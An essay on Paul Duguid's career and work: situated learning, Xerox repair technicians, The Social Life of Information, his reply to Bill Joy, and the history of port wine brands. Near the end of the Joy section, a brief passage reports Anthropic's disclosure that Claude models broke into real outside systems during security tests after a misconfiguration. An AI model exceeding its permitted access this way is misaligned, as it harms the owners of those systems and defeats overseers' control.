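# Paul Duguid: his career and his work on learning, trade and the history of information

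## Career, and research at Xerox on how people learn at work

Paul Duguid is an adjunct professor at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley. He writes about how people learn at work and about the history of trade and information. He wrote *The Social Life of Information* (2000) with John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto through the 1990s, and has also written about the port wine trade and trademarks. According to *Paul Duguid*, a profile by CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, his early jobs gave him a lasting interest in work, learning and research, in how each "gets reduced to 'information'", and in what is lost when that happens.

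Those early jobs were at two institutions in Palo Alto, California. Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center, was the laboratory where the copier company developed the Alto computer and a graphical interface from which Apple and Microsoft later profited. The Institute for Research on Learning (IRL), which was affiliated with PARC, studied how people learn in schools and at work. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger were also associates there. Their 1991 book *Situated Learning* put forward the idea of a community of practice, a group of people who do the same work together and learn it from one another as they do it.

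Duguid belonged to IRL first, and then worked as a consultant at PARC from 1989 to 2001. The dates come from *Paul Duguid* (2007), a biographical note whose wording dates from before spring 2003. It lists his later posts as a research specialist in Social and Cultural Studies in Education at Berkeley, a part-time visiting professorship at Copenhagen Business School and, for spring 2003, a research post at the École Polytechnique in Paris. By 2006 he was an adjunct professor in Berkeley's School of Information and also held appointments at Queen Mary, University of London, and at Santa Clara University, according to SSP's *Closing Keynote Address* (2006), a speaker's biography from the Society for Scholarly Publishing. His biography in SSP's *Beyond the Page* (2007) gives his London title as professorial research fellow. Harvard's *Paul Duguid*, a page on a site about the history of information,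 gives the same Berkeley title.

### Two experts and a photocopier

PARC employed anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Brown and Duguid based much of their early work on the anthropologists' findings, which they interpreted without doing fieldwork themselves.

In 1983 Lucy Suchman, then an intern at PARC, filmed people there trying to use the Xerox 8200, a supposedly user-friendly copier. One film shows Ronald Kaplan, a computational linguist, and Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, trying to copy one of Kaplan's articles. They tried for over an hour and a half and failed. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Stewart Brand repeats the historian John Tinnell's account of Brown showing the film to managers at Xerox headquarters in Rochester, New York. One manager slammed his fist on the table and asked whether Brown had got the pair off a loading dock, and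 Brown then told the room who they were.

This is an anecdote about two people and one machine, and it has passed through several tellers. Still, it refutes the manager's explanation that the users were stupid. Kaplan and Newell were intelligent and knew a great deal about computers, but that didn't help them enough with this machine. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman went on to argue that a plan is different from what people do in an actual situation.

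### Situated learning

Two years later, in *Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning* (1989), Brown, the researcher Allan Collins and Duguid made a much larger claim along the same lines. They argued that the activity and setting in which people learn something become part of what they know, a view called situated learning. They thought most schools assumed instead that a teacher can separate knowledge from its setting and hand it over. They cited Suchman and added a remark that fits her film well, that people need the machine to understand the manual as much as they need the manual to understand the machine.

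Some of their evidence came from how people learn vocabulary. George Miller and Patricia Gildea had estimated that the average 17-year-old has learned about 5,000 words a year, or 13 a day, by listening, talking and reading. In class, pupils can learn only 100 to 200 words a year from dictionary definitions, and they often cannot use the words they learn this way. One wrote, "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup." The comparison of speeds is loose, since children spend far more hours in conversation than in vocabulary lessons. The pupil's sentence is better evidence, because the pupil had presumably read a definition of "stimulate" that mentioned stirring, but lacked the experience from which other speakers learn what sort of stirring the word covers.

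Brown and colleagues concluded from such cases that concepts are like tools. A person can own a tool and even talk sensibly about it without being able to use it, as with the attachment on old pocket knives for getting stones out of horses' hooves. Learning to use a tool means picking up the habits of the people who work with it. Carpenters and cabinet makers use chisels differently, and physicists and engineers use the same formula differently.

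Their most memorable example came from Lave, who had observed a Weight Watchers class. A dieter had to serve three-quarters of his cottage cheese allowance, which was two-thirds of a cup. He said he had taken calculus in college, then paused and said he had the answer. He filled a measuring cup to the two-thirds mark, tipped the cheese onto a board, patted it into a circle, cut a cross in it and took one quarter away. He used the cup, board and knife to do part of the calculation, and never worked out that ¾ × ⅔ = ½. Brown and colleagues thought that people ordinarily reason this way outside school.

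For schools they recommended "cognitive apprenticeship", in which pupils join in real work with someone who practises the subject. Alan Schoenfeld's mathematics students, for example, made a magic square by arranging the digits 1 to 9 so that every row, column and diagonal had the same sum. Most classes would have stopped there, but Schoenfeld's went on to look for other magic squares and for an algebraic form that described them, as mathematicians would have done. They called the paper "deliberately speculative", but concluded that teaching that embeds learning in authentic situations is essential, not just useful.

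In 1996 three cognitive scientists, John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon, criticized the situated learning movement as a whole. Education Week (1996) reported that they judged many of its more sweeping claims "misguided" and "inaccurate" in light of existing research. *A Critique of Situated Cognition*, a summary from the Mathematical Association of America, gives some of their reasons. Brazilian street sellers who price their goods correctly cannot answer similar questions at school. The three replied that this shows a skill from the street may fail in the classroom, but not that shopkeepers cannot use the arithmetic they learned at school. They added that reading plainly carries over from one setting to another, and that experiments on transfer between tasks have had successes as well as failures. In *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education*,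 they also defended breaking knowledge into elements and teaching them out of context, a practice that the situated view puts in doubt.

In 1989 the education researcher Annemarie Palincsar made a related charge, that Brown and Duguid praised the implicit and denounced the abstract. They replied in *Stolen Knowledge* (1996) that people make abstractions in particular settings for particular purposes, and that trouble starts when someone detaches an abstraction from the practice that produced it or imposes it on a different one. The title comes from the Indian poet Rabindranath Tagore, who learned nothing from a musician determined to teach him, but "stole" a good deal by listening to the man play for pleasure. On this view, designers of schools and workplaces should make it easy for people to learn in this way.

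The reply is reasonable, but it concedes part of the argument. If abstractions work well wherever people have a practice to attach them to, then experiments have to determine how far a given lesson transfers, as Anderson and colleagues said. The street sellers and the readers both fit that weaker claim, but neither case supports the word "essential".

### What the repair technicians knew

The situated view looks stronger in the workplace, where Brown and Duguid did most of their work. Their main workplace case was Julian Orr's study of Xerox repair technicians. Orr came to PARC in 1979 to give technical support for the Alto and a colour laser printer. By 1984, with Brown's encouragement, he was studying the technicians who serviced copiers in customers' offices. He took the company's three-week course on one model, the 1075, so he could follow their talk, and published the full study as *Talking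 About Machines* in 1996.

Xerox gave the technicians manuals built around decision trees, in which they ran a test and then turned to the page for its result. The manuals directed them to a repair without explaining the machine, and didn't cover the many faults that turned up after the engineers had written them. The designers of the 1075 expected customers to make fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but customers made six or seven times that many. According to Brand, users' own mistakes caused about half of the problems. Brown recalled that technicians gained some prestige by leaving the big manuals behind on a call, although they did trust the wiring schematics, which let them reason from cause to effect.

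When the manual failed, the technicians told each other stories. Orr recorded one about an improved circuit board for the 1075. The old board burned out whenever there was a short in a dicorotron, one of four parts that manage the electrical fields used in copying. With the new board, the machine shut down instead and showed the error code E053. The manual's page for E053 listed various components to replace but didn't mention dicorotrons. If someone ran the machine to failure often enough, a second code, F066, sometimes appeared, and its page led straight to the faulty part. The man telling the story had spent four hours with a colleague finding this out, and anyone who heard him could find the fault much faster.

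Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, turned Orr's findings into a general argument about organizations. They began by distinguishing work as a company describes it, which they called canonical, from work as people do it. Technicians were supposed to follow a decision tree, but they pieced together an account of what had gone wrong from the customer's complaint, the bad copies in the wastebasket and the cases their colleagues had told them about. Managers who mistake the description for the work will misjudge what helps people do it. Many at Xerox headquarters made this mistake when they read Orr's results and concluded that technicians were wasting company time by chatting.

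On this account, a newcomer cannot learn the job just by studying the manual, because much of the work consists of diagnosis through talk. The newcomer has to learn how technicians talk, what they notice and which stories bear on which symptoms, and can learn this only in their company. Learning the job is therefore largely the same process as becoming a member of the group.

A manual never covers everything that can happen to a machine. Parts change and customers find new ways to misuse the machine, so the people on site have to innovate. The four hours with the dicorotron were a small piece of research, although research was not in anyone's job description. Brown and Duguid therefore held that working, learning and innovating are closely connected, and that a company can redesign itself to improve all three. They argued that it should start by recognizing and supporting the informal groups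 in which all three happen.

Cox (2005) pointed out in *What are communities of practice?* that all of the 1991 paper's evidence comes from Orr, whose technicians may have been unusual. Their manuals were exceptionally poor, though they still regarded them as a useful resource. Management was threatening their status, which gave them a reason to stick together, and they had places to meet where no supervisor was watching. Cox infers that communities of practice have less room to operate where formal instructions and training are good. Orr did not use the term "community of practice"; he wrote of an "occupational community", which people can belong to because they have similar jobs, even if they don't work together. The 1991 paper makes a good case that official descriptions of work leave things out, but how much they leave out will vary from job to job, and one study cannot measure that variation.

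### Why knowledge sticks and leaks

A decade later Brown and Duguid applied the same idea to a puzzle in management research. *Knowledge and Organization* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), which *Organization Science* published in 2001, noted that some researchers described knowledge as "sticky" because firms struggle to move it between departments, while others described it as "leaky" because it escapes to competitors. The usual explanation was that explicit knowledge, which people can write down, leaks, while tacit knowledge, which they can't, sticks.

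The same knowledge can be hard to spread within a firm and still leak out to other firms. PARC researchers developed a graphical user interface that Xerox largely failed to exploit, and Apple and then Microsoft made money from it. Treating each firm as a single culture within which ideas move freely does not explain why knowledge sticks inside firms. Brown and Duguid observed that a chief executive and a technician at the same large company probably each have more in common with their counterparts elsewhere than with each other.

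Their own answer drew on two philosophers, Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi. A person can know all the rules of chess and still not know how to play, because that comes only from playing. Explicit knowledge is therefore useful only to people who already have the practical skill to apply it, and it spreads easily between people who do similar work. They wrote, "Knowledge, in short, runs on rails laid by practice." Xerox had about 24,000 technicians, far too many to form one community, and most of them would never meet. Brown and Duguid called this looser kind of group a network of practice. It also included technicians at rival firms, so knowledge could spread out of the company. Researchers at PARC shared a network with researchers at Apple but not with Xerox's own product engineers.

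They had watched this happen with another PARC invention, a new imaging technology. Engineers compared test results for its key parts with the values they expected from similar parts in existing printers, and judged it inadequate. The two sides stopped trusting each other and nearly stopped talking. Some of the engineers' measures eventually turned out not to apply to the new device. Appeals to trust or company loyalty would not have fixed the problem, because the two groups had learned to judge a machine by different tests.

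Firms should avoid trying too hard to stop knowledge from leaking out, because this may also block ideas that would have come in by the same routes, and may make their specialists more loyal to peers outside. Inside the firm, managers should get communities to negotiate with each other, using people who have worked in both and shared documents that reveal their differences.

Explaining the spread of ideas by shared practice is circular unless an observer can tell which groups share a practice before seeing whether ideas pass between them. The imaging case mostly avoids this problem, since someone could have compared the two groups' tests before the groups fell out. The interface story is weaker, and Brown and Duguid admitted it was anecdotal. They also conceded that their approach tends to exaggerate the divisions within a firm.

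### Power, and what Xerox did next

The most serious objection to the idea concerns power. Contu and Willmott (2003), in *Re-Embedding Situatedness*, argued that Lave and Wenger had begun to show how power relations shape learning, but that writers on organizations had dropped this part and kept what managers could use. They used Orr's technicians as their example. Cox made a similar complaint about the 1991 paper. Lave and Wenger's communities contain masters and apprentices, who have reasons to quarrel, whereas Brown and Duguid's technicians appear as equals in a harmonious group.

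Orr's material did contain a conflict. He wrote that managers tried to control employees by controlling the knowledge the job required, and that they could hire cheaper people if workers only had to follow the manual. Brown and Duguid were aware of this. In *Stolen Knowledge* they referred to training that sets out to deskill workers, and warned that communities can be "diffuse, fragmented, and contentious". In the paper on sticky knowledge they added that communities of practice may be cold or coercive, and wondered how far the idea would have spread if Lave and Wenger had used the word "cadre" or "commune" instead. These remarks correct the rosy picture, but they fall short of the analysis Contu and Willmott were asking for, of who gets to join a community, whose stories count, and what the company does with the results.

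Cox describes part of what Xerox did with the results. The company gave technicians radios so that they could talk to one another, but also used the radios to justify making some technicians redundant. A group of its designers stopped working on an expert system that would have given technicians instructions, and instead built a tool for sharing tips. It started in France as Colombos, on the Minitel network, and grew into Eureka, a worldwide database. Each entry describes a problem, its cause and its solution, and names the technician who found it. The entries leave out the long stories and most of the detail they contained about particular machines and customers, but users seem satisfied and Xerox can measure the benefit.

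Cox concluded that a company can profit from communities of practice without fostering them, by channelling what they know into an ordinary managed system. This counts against the 1991 advice but is easier to reconcile with the later paper, since a short entry about an error code is useful only to readers who already know how to repair copiers. A technician also still has to work out a new fault before anyone can enter it in the database.

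## The Social Life of Information and the reply to Bill Joy

In *The Social Life of Information* (Harvard Business School Press, March 2000), Brown and Duguid argued that people rely on communities, organizations and institutions to work out what a piece of information means and whether to believe it. They thought that people who forecast the effects of the internet were making a mistake about society similar to that of the Xerox managers who had mistaken a manual for the work it described. They argued that anyone who looks only at the information, or only at the machine that carries it, will make bad predictions and design bad products.

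### Tunnel vision, endism and the six Ds

Brown and Duguid called this fault tunnel vision, after the condition that lets a driver see the road ahead but not the cyclist alongside. One example was a colleague at Berkeley who was delighted that the university's digital library gave him "direct" access to information. Publishers, editors, referees and cataloguers had worked to provide it, as had the students who paid their way through college by scanning and shelving books. He overlooked them because they did their jobs well. Designers can make the same mistake, and Brown and Duguid called the result tunnel design. For example, when the instruction cards on Xerox copiers became hard to navigate, someone suggested adding a second set of cards to explain the first.

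Tunnel vision tends to lead forecasters to "endism", the belief that a new technology will end whatever came before it. In the first chapter of *The Social Life of Information*, Brown and Duguid listed what was supposedly ending, including the press, brokers, firms, universities, government, cities and the nation-state. Similar forecasts had been wrong before. *Business Week* announced in 1975 that the paperless office was close, but over the following decade offices used printers and copiers more than ever and adopted the fax machine as well. Brown and Duguid expected many particular institutions to fail, but they objected to the idea that people would soon need no institutions at all.

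They saw a set of long words beginning with "de-" or "dis-" behind endism, and called them the six Ds. The book's list is demassification, decentralization, denationalization, despacialization, disintermediation (cutting out go-betweens such as brokers) and disaggregation. They replaced denationalization with demarketization in both of their replies to Bill Joy, and in a note in the book they offer displacement and devolution as further candidates. The argument doesn't depend on which six they chose. All the words suggest that technology is breaking society down in one direction, from large groups into individuals with information.

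Their main counterexample was the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in the 1930s that firms exist because finding trading partners and making and enforcing contracts costs money. The business writers Larry Downes and Chunka Mui reasoned that computers were cutting these costs, so firms would shrink, and they called this the Law of Diminishing Firms. When Microsoft passed General Motors in market value, it had barely 25,000 employees to GM's 600,000. But GM was shrinking while Microsoft was still growing. Government lawyers expected mergers to reach two trillion dollars for the first time in 1998. The Ds could also work against each other, since disintermediation centralizes control when a few big companies replace many small middlemen.

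Brown and Duguid declined to propose a law of growing firms instead, because that would also assume that firms change in a single direction. This was sensible, but it made their position hard to refute. They admitted they had written "more a book of questions than answers".

### A forecast against the figures

In *Don't Count Society Out*, the longer of the replies to Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) used official statistics to challenge the forecast that workers would leave the office and set up on their own in "electronic cottages". Futurists had said this for years, and many assumed that the internet would soon make it happen by making it cheaper to communicate and trade. If so, self-employment should have soared in the late 1990s. Citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Brown and Duguid wrote that 1994 to 1999 was the first five-year span since 1960 in which the number of self-employed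 people outside farming fell.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unincorporated self-employed persons in nonagricultural industries by sex, 1976-2002 annual averages* shows the fall. The number of self-employed fell from 9.003 million to 8.790 million, while total employment outside farming grew by about 10.6 million. Their share of workers dropped from 7.5% to 6.8%. If the share had held steady, about a million more people would have been self-employed in 1999.

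This count excludes owners who have incorporated their businesses, because they are legally employees of their own companies. A consultant who incorporated would drop out of the count while doing the same work. But Karoly and Zissimopoulos (2004), in *Self-employment among older U.S. workers*, reported that self-employment fell even with these owners included, from 12.1% of the whole workforce in 1994 to 10.5% in 2002.

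The claim that this fall was the "first" is less certain. A redesign of the survey in January 1994 raised the number of people recorded as self-employed. The redesign cannot explain the fall between 1994 and 1999, since both years came after it, but it does inflate growth over periods that began before it and ended after it. The count rose by only 3,000 between 1993 and 1998, and it might well have fallen under the old wording.

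Brown and Duguid also went too far when they wrote that people were "leaving self-employment to join organizations". Totals cannot show who moved where, and the fall may have happened because fewer people were starting out on their own. By 2004 the number of self-employed people was back up to about 9.5 million, but that was only 6.9% of workers. The predicted rush out of the office had not happened in the web's first decade.

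### A critic, and a second look in 2017

Martha Farnsworth Riche accepted most of the book's evidence but disliked its approach. In *Technology and People* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), she compared reading it to overhearing one side of a loud professional argument in an airline lounge. She retold with approval the book's story of Chiat/Day, an advertising firm that made its staff collect a phone and computer and find a new desk each day. Employees refused to return the equipment and fought over seats near people who could help them.

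Her main complaint was that Brown and Duguid looked for what technology could not replace instead of asking what people wanted. She knew of a liquor distributor whose chief executive turned down a data-heavy way of planning inventory because he liked sending sales representatives to chat with shop owners. The complaint is partly fair, but Brown and Duguid watched which tools and habits people refuse to give up, and that is one way of finding out what people want.

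For the 2017 edition of *The Social Life of Information*, Brown and Duguid wrote a preface, "Reassessing the Social", and a new introduction to each chapter. In a passage of the preface quoted in Morris's review of that edition, also titled *The Social Life of Information*, they observed that there was now a great deal of talk about the social, but that it was often unclear what people meant by it. They insisted that the social was more than an outgrowth of individualism.

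David Weinberger, who had been one of the internet utopians the book was aimed at, wrote an introduction to the new edition. In *The social life of info*, Weinberger (2017) judged that the book stood up well but that its authors were "pretty sour about the Net". He saw more people building knowledge together online than they did. Xerox's Eureka database supports his view, since it let technicians who would never meet share what they had learned.

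### Joy's warning

Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule, could make humanity extinct. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but soon small groups might need only knowledge to do comparable damage. Unlike bombs, the new technologies could also copy themselves. Joy thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and saw "no plan, no control, no brakes". He rejected defensive shields as unachievable or too dangerous in themselves. He called instead for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

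### The reply

Brown and Duguid (2000) answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, published in the magazine *The Industry Standard* on 13 April. They expanded the essay into the 2001 chapter. They wrote that Joy was no Luddite and that everyone should listen to him, but that he could not see the controls on the juggernaut he described. This was because he shared the technological determinism of the optimists who usually filled *Wired*, the belief that a technology by itself settles what will happen to society. Optimists and pessimists who hold this belief differ only about whether they like what is coming.

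Brown and Duguid preferred the idea of co-evolution, in which technology and society continually shape each other. The printing press and the railway changed society, but governments, courts, markets and social movements also influenced how both technologies developed. Joy was not a strict determinist, since he thought people could still choose to stop, but he said little about what they were already doing.

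Their main precedent was nuclear power. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that uranium would heat and light the home, that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would drive the car, and that families would make most journeys by nuclear rocket. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Technical problems, costs, protest, regulation and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had held the number down. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

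This is good evidence that forecasts fail, but weaker evidence that people can stop a dangerous technology, because nobody ever had a working car reactor. Some of the resistance to nuclear power also came from people who had seen an accident, whereas Joy worried that the first accident with self-copying machines might be impossible to recover from.

Genetic engineering is a better case, because it already worked. In the late 1990s it seemed unstoppable in agriculture. Then protesters in India attacked companies that sold engineered seeds, European groups put up legal and regulatory obstacles, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, and was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated. Nobody could have foreseen this by studying the technology alone.

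Joy had said, however, that his concern was narrower than engineered food. He feared that a government, a terrorist or a careless laboratory would release an engineered plague. A boycott can stop a company that needs customers, but not a terrorist. On laboratories, Brown and Duguid answered that government bodies monitor many of them and that researchers, who compete and collaborate, constantly watch each other's work. This oversight would help against accidents, and perhaps against a rogue employee, but less against someone working alone. Brown and Duguid conceded in a note that people who cut themselves off from others can be a significant threat, though "hardly to society as a whole".

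Brown and Duguid thought it was too early to restrain nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler, two of its main proponents, had worked with them at PARC, designing and simulating molecular devices on computers. The simulations showed that such devices were possible in theory, but no one had laid out a detailed route to a practical system, and Brown and Duguid thought useful ones were probably decades away. Joy thought that "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost any product, would quite likely be developed within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020.

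### Machines without a social life

They were much less successful on robots. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense, language or social skills of a five-year-old. They cited a conference at MIT in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and collectively answered zero.

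Drawing on their work on learning, they argued that people learn to speak, think and judge by living among other people, and that robots have no social existence. Artificial life would therefore remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it, at least until it could enter a debate, take a class, get through a committee meeting or join a union.

AI can now enter a debate, and Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found it more persuasive than debate champions. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math described how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version of a roughly 15,000-page proof. The agents took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments. Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent machines looks much better than Brown and Duguid's prediction that simple common sense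 would elude robots "for a long time to come".

A defender of situated learning could point out that these systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and so acquired a social life indirectly from people. That may save the theory of learning, but not the reply to Joy, which was based on the assumption that machines without a social life would not become capable.

### Replication and its surroundings

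Their argument about self-replication holds up better, because it doesn't assume that machines are stupid. Nothing copies itself without a suitable environment. An Australasian seaweed that escaped through aquarium pipes was spreading over the sea floor off France and California, but only because the conditions suited it and it had no predators there. Merkle said that artificial replicators worked only in carefully controlled surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. People can also organize to change a replicator's environment. They have done this to germs through hand washing, sanitary codes and disease tracking, and they can disconnect a computer from a network.

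This argument is convincing for a nanomachine that needs special laboratory conditions. It is less reassuring about an engineered virus, which can replicate in human bodies and may kill a great many people even if it eventually dies out.

Brown and Duguid accepted much of Joy's argument. They called the release of a damaging organism a grave matter and thought people might do savage things to one another with the new technologies. They also admitted that changing an environment can do lasting harm, as the use of DDT against malaria had. But they thought the gap between such damage and the end of society was more like the gap between a million and infinity than the one between one and a million.

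They also warned against overreaction, since an exaggerated fear of technology could make civil liberties look like a luxury. Their example was Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population grows by doubling while the food supply grows by fixed amounts. By his reckoning, population would grow 256-fold by 2000 and food production only ninefold. In fact population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace, but his calculations had already provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

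### New institutions, and warnings that people heed

Brown and Duguid did not think existing controls would be enough. They wanted people to put as much energy into inventing institutions as they had into technology. Drawing on Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, they recalled that Americans had responded to the upheavals of the late nineteenth century with anti-trust laws and a wave of new associations, including the American Red Cross and the NAACP. The atomic age had produced the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

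Brown and Duguid contrasted this with Joy's remedy, which they described as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work. That description understates his proposal, because Joy also asked for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. He took hope from the American decision to give those weapons up. Both sides wanted institutions, but Joy wanted his to stop certain research, while Brown and Duguid left mostly open what theirs should do.

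Some new brakes of this kind now exist for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. But the controlled environments on which Brown and Duguid relied can fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, as Brown and Duguid hoped laboratories would, but only after the break-ins.

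Their most hopeful argument was that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. In the 2000 essay they called the prophecies of Malthus and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society, "self-unfulfilling" because people acted on them. Malthus is a poor example, because in their own chapter they attributed the failure of his prediction to better farming and the move to towns, and gave no evidence that his warning led to either.

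The chapter's example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and then warned of its dangers. He fits better, though only in part. Regulators and treaties did follow, but as Joy recounted, the 1946 plan for international control of atomic weapons failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the arms race went ahead.

A longer list of warnings that people heeded would not settle the matter either. The historical record can contain only dangers that humanity survived, because nobody would be left to record an ignored warning of extinction. Many of the successful warnings also took years of argument and organizing, and Joy feared a breakthrough too sudden to allow for that. Brown and Duguid agreed that people could not dismiss Joy just because earlier prophets had been wrong, and that people would have to act to prove him wrong too.

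## Port wine, brands and trademarks

Duguid is also a business historian, and much of his work in that field concerns how people decide what to believe about something they cannot easily check, a practical version of a problem from *The Social Life of Information*. His main case is port, a sweet wine strengthened with brandy. Someone who bought a cask in London in 1800 could not be sure where the wine came from or what merchants had added to it, so they had to take somebody's word for it.

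### From the Douro to Britain

Port comes from the Douro valley in northern Portugal. Growers there sold grapes or new wine to merchants. The merchants added brandy to stop fermentation, blended and aged the wine in warehouses across the river from Porto, and shipped most of it to Britain. Importers sold it to wine merchants and innkeepers, who usually blended it further.

The British taste for port owed much to politics. Wars, bans and punitive duties cut off French wine, and the Methuen Treaty of 1703 gave Portuguese wine a favourable tariff in return for opening Portugal to British woollens. Duguid (2015) argued in *De Londres à Porto* that a description of this market must cover the conflict between Britain and France, and even the one between the English and the Scots, because politics can shape what people like to drink.

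Rising demand also encouraged fraud. Merchants passed off wine from other parts of Portugal as port, British drinkers complained of adulteration, and by the 1750s the Douro's growers faced ruin. In 1756 the Portuguese crown chartered a privileged company, usually called the Companhia, to regulate the trade. It drew a boundary around the vineyards that could supply true port, stamped their wine, limited each year's output and set the prices that merchants paid. According to *A Mercantilist Brand* (Câmara, da Silva Lopes and Fredona, 2023), this was the world's first regional appellation, a place name reserved for products from that place.

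### Why specialists took over

Duguid (2005), in *Networks and Knowledge*, argued that specialists gradually replaced general traders in the port trade between 1703 and 1860, although historians often treat dealing in many goods as typical of merchants in this period. The general traders who dominated at first probably included the novelist Daniel Defoe, who claimed to have taken 700 pipes (casks of 128 imperial gallons) to England in a single year. Duguid thought one could almost measure a firm's success by how far it had given up other goods. In 1801 Porto exported 78,606 pipes, a total it did not pass until 1918.

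His explanation was that specialists were better at handling quality and the knowledge that port required. He worked from the letterbooks and accounts of three British firms in Porto, Hunt, Offley and Sandeman, and from the registers of the Companhia and the customs house. The wine varied, and exporters argued with their agents in the Douro about how much brandy to add. Customers still asked for wine "identically the same as before", and in 1824 Sandeman's Porto house protested that it could not guarantee this after so long.

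Exporters could not learn all this without leaving Porto. About 1,970 growers worked in the export region in 1770, and in the late eighteenth century Hunt bought an average of only 16 pipes from each of its suppliers. Exporters therefore relied on *comissários*, brokers who dealt with the growers for them. Hunt worked with one broker from about 1780 until he died in 1835, and another firm, Quarles Harris, employed brokers who were probably three generations of one family.

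Growers mattered much less. Only two supplied Hunt for more than five years, and one was the broker himself. In about 1788 some growers sent Hunt angry letters after testimony exposed them for seeking excess payments, but Duguid thought the firm hardly needed their loyalty.

Adam Smith described a "speculative trader" who might deal in corn one year and wine the next. Such a trader would have struggled to build a connection like Hunt's, so Duguid's account is plausible. But it is hard to separate the effect of knowledge from that of regulation, since registered exporters also had preferential access to the wine fair. In *Action at a Distance*, Duguid himself gave diplomacy, taxes and regulation a large part in forming the chain. Not every specialist dealt only in wine, either. Câmara and colleagues recount that Hunt, under the name Hunt, Roope & Co., also shipped port and salt to Newfoundland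 and imported codfish.

### Who could vouch for a cask

Suppose Sandeman bought a cask in about 1820 from Braz Gonçalves Pereira, one of its long-term suppliers. Its broker in the Douro could vouch for the wine because he knew the grower and wanted Sandeman's business again the next year. The Companhia could vouch that the wine came from the right region, but its stamp was the same for every exporter, so a buyer could not use it to choose between them.

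In Porto the wine went into Sandeman's warehouse. Exporters blended wines from different growers, and after that only the exporter knew what was in a cask. A grower's name could still help if the wine was all his. When some pipes were rejected in 1821, the Porto house told its London partners that the pipes held "the genuine wines of Braz Gl'z", an abbreviation it evidently expected them to understand. The London house sold to retail merchants, who could vouch for the wine to their own customers but had to trust London about what had happened in Portugal.

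Most drinkers knew only the retailer. Few records survive from the shops, so Duguid also looked at novels. In a scene in Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* set before the battle of Waterloo, George Osborne names two retailers when he asks whether the claret is "Adamson's or Carbonell's". In Trollope's *The Prime Minister*, set some sixty years later, a character says that his champagne came from Madame Cliquot's cellars and also names the English merchants who sold it. Both novelists presumably chose names that their readers would find natural, though the wines are French, not port, and Thackeray was writing three decades after Waterloo.

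### The struggle over the name

Every trader along the chain had a reason to want his own name on the wine. A wine merchant whose customers asked for port under his name could change shippers without their noticing, but if they asked for Sandeman's, he had to buy from Sandeman.

For decades the Companhia helped hold the chain together. Duguid studied its declining years with the business historian Teresa da Silva Lopes, in papers that included *Ambiguous Company* (1999) and *Divide and Rule* (2000). The rules affected some traders more than others. Portuguese exporters, for instance, had trouble finding shipping insurance in their controlled home market, while British firms insured themselves in London. Still, Duguid counted 341 Portuguese exporters in the customs lists for 1809 to 1840, against 96 English ones and 44 other foreigners. He could not explain how the Portuguese had won such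 a large share of the trade, which they later lost. British merchants complained about the Companhia throughout its life, but Câmara and colleagues, citing Duguid's research, think it may have done them more good than harm.

Portugal abolished the Companhia's privileges in 1834, after a civil war. It revived the company in a weaker form in 1838 and ended its regulatory powers in 1852. In *Action at a Distance*, Duguid argued that the loss of this support left traders competing for control with the people whose cooperation they needed. He called this a vertical brand war because the competing firms were at different stages of the same chain.

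The exporter's name usually became the brand. Sandeman avoided this conflict because its houses in Porto and London shared a name. The firm of Lucas, Gonne & Gribble handled Croft's port in Britain, but Croft's name became the brand. Duguid saw the last stage as vertical integration, in which one firm controls several steps between the vineyard and the buyer. In the 1830s Offley leased a famous vineyard, the Quinta da Boa Vista, which it managed from Porto, and Sandeman leased another.

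The brand names are better evidence of a shift in power than the two leases, which are weak evidence that exporters had taken over growing grapes. Sandeman still depended heavily on other people's wine in 1834, when it bought 5,000 pipes from a single supplier, Ferreira.

### Did big manufacturers invent the brand?

The port trade fits badly with the usual history of brands. In *Scale and Scope* (1990), the business historian Alfred Chandler described an industrial revolution, led by the United States, that changed production, then packaging, then branding and finally advertising. The historian Mira Wilkins connected modern brands with changes in American law. On this view, large corporations created brands in the late nineteenth century to compete with one another.

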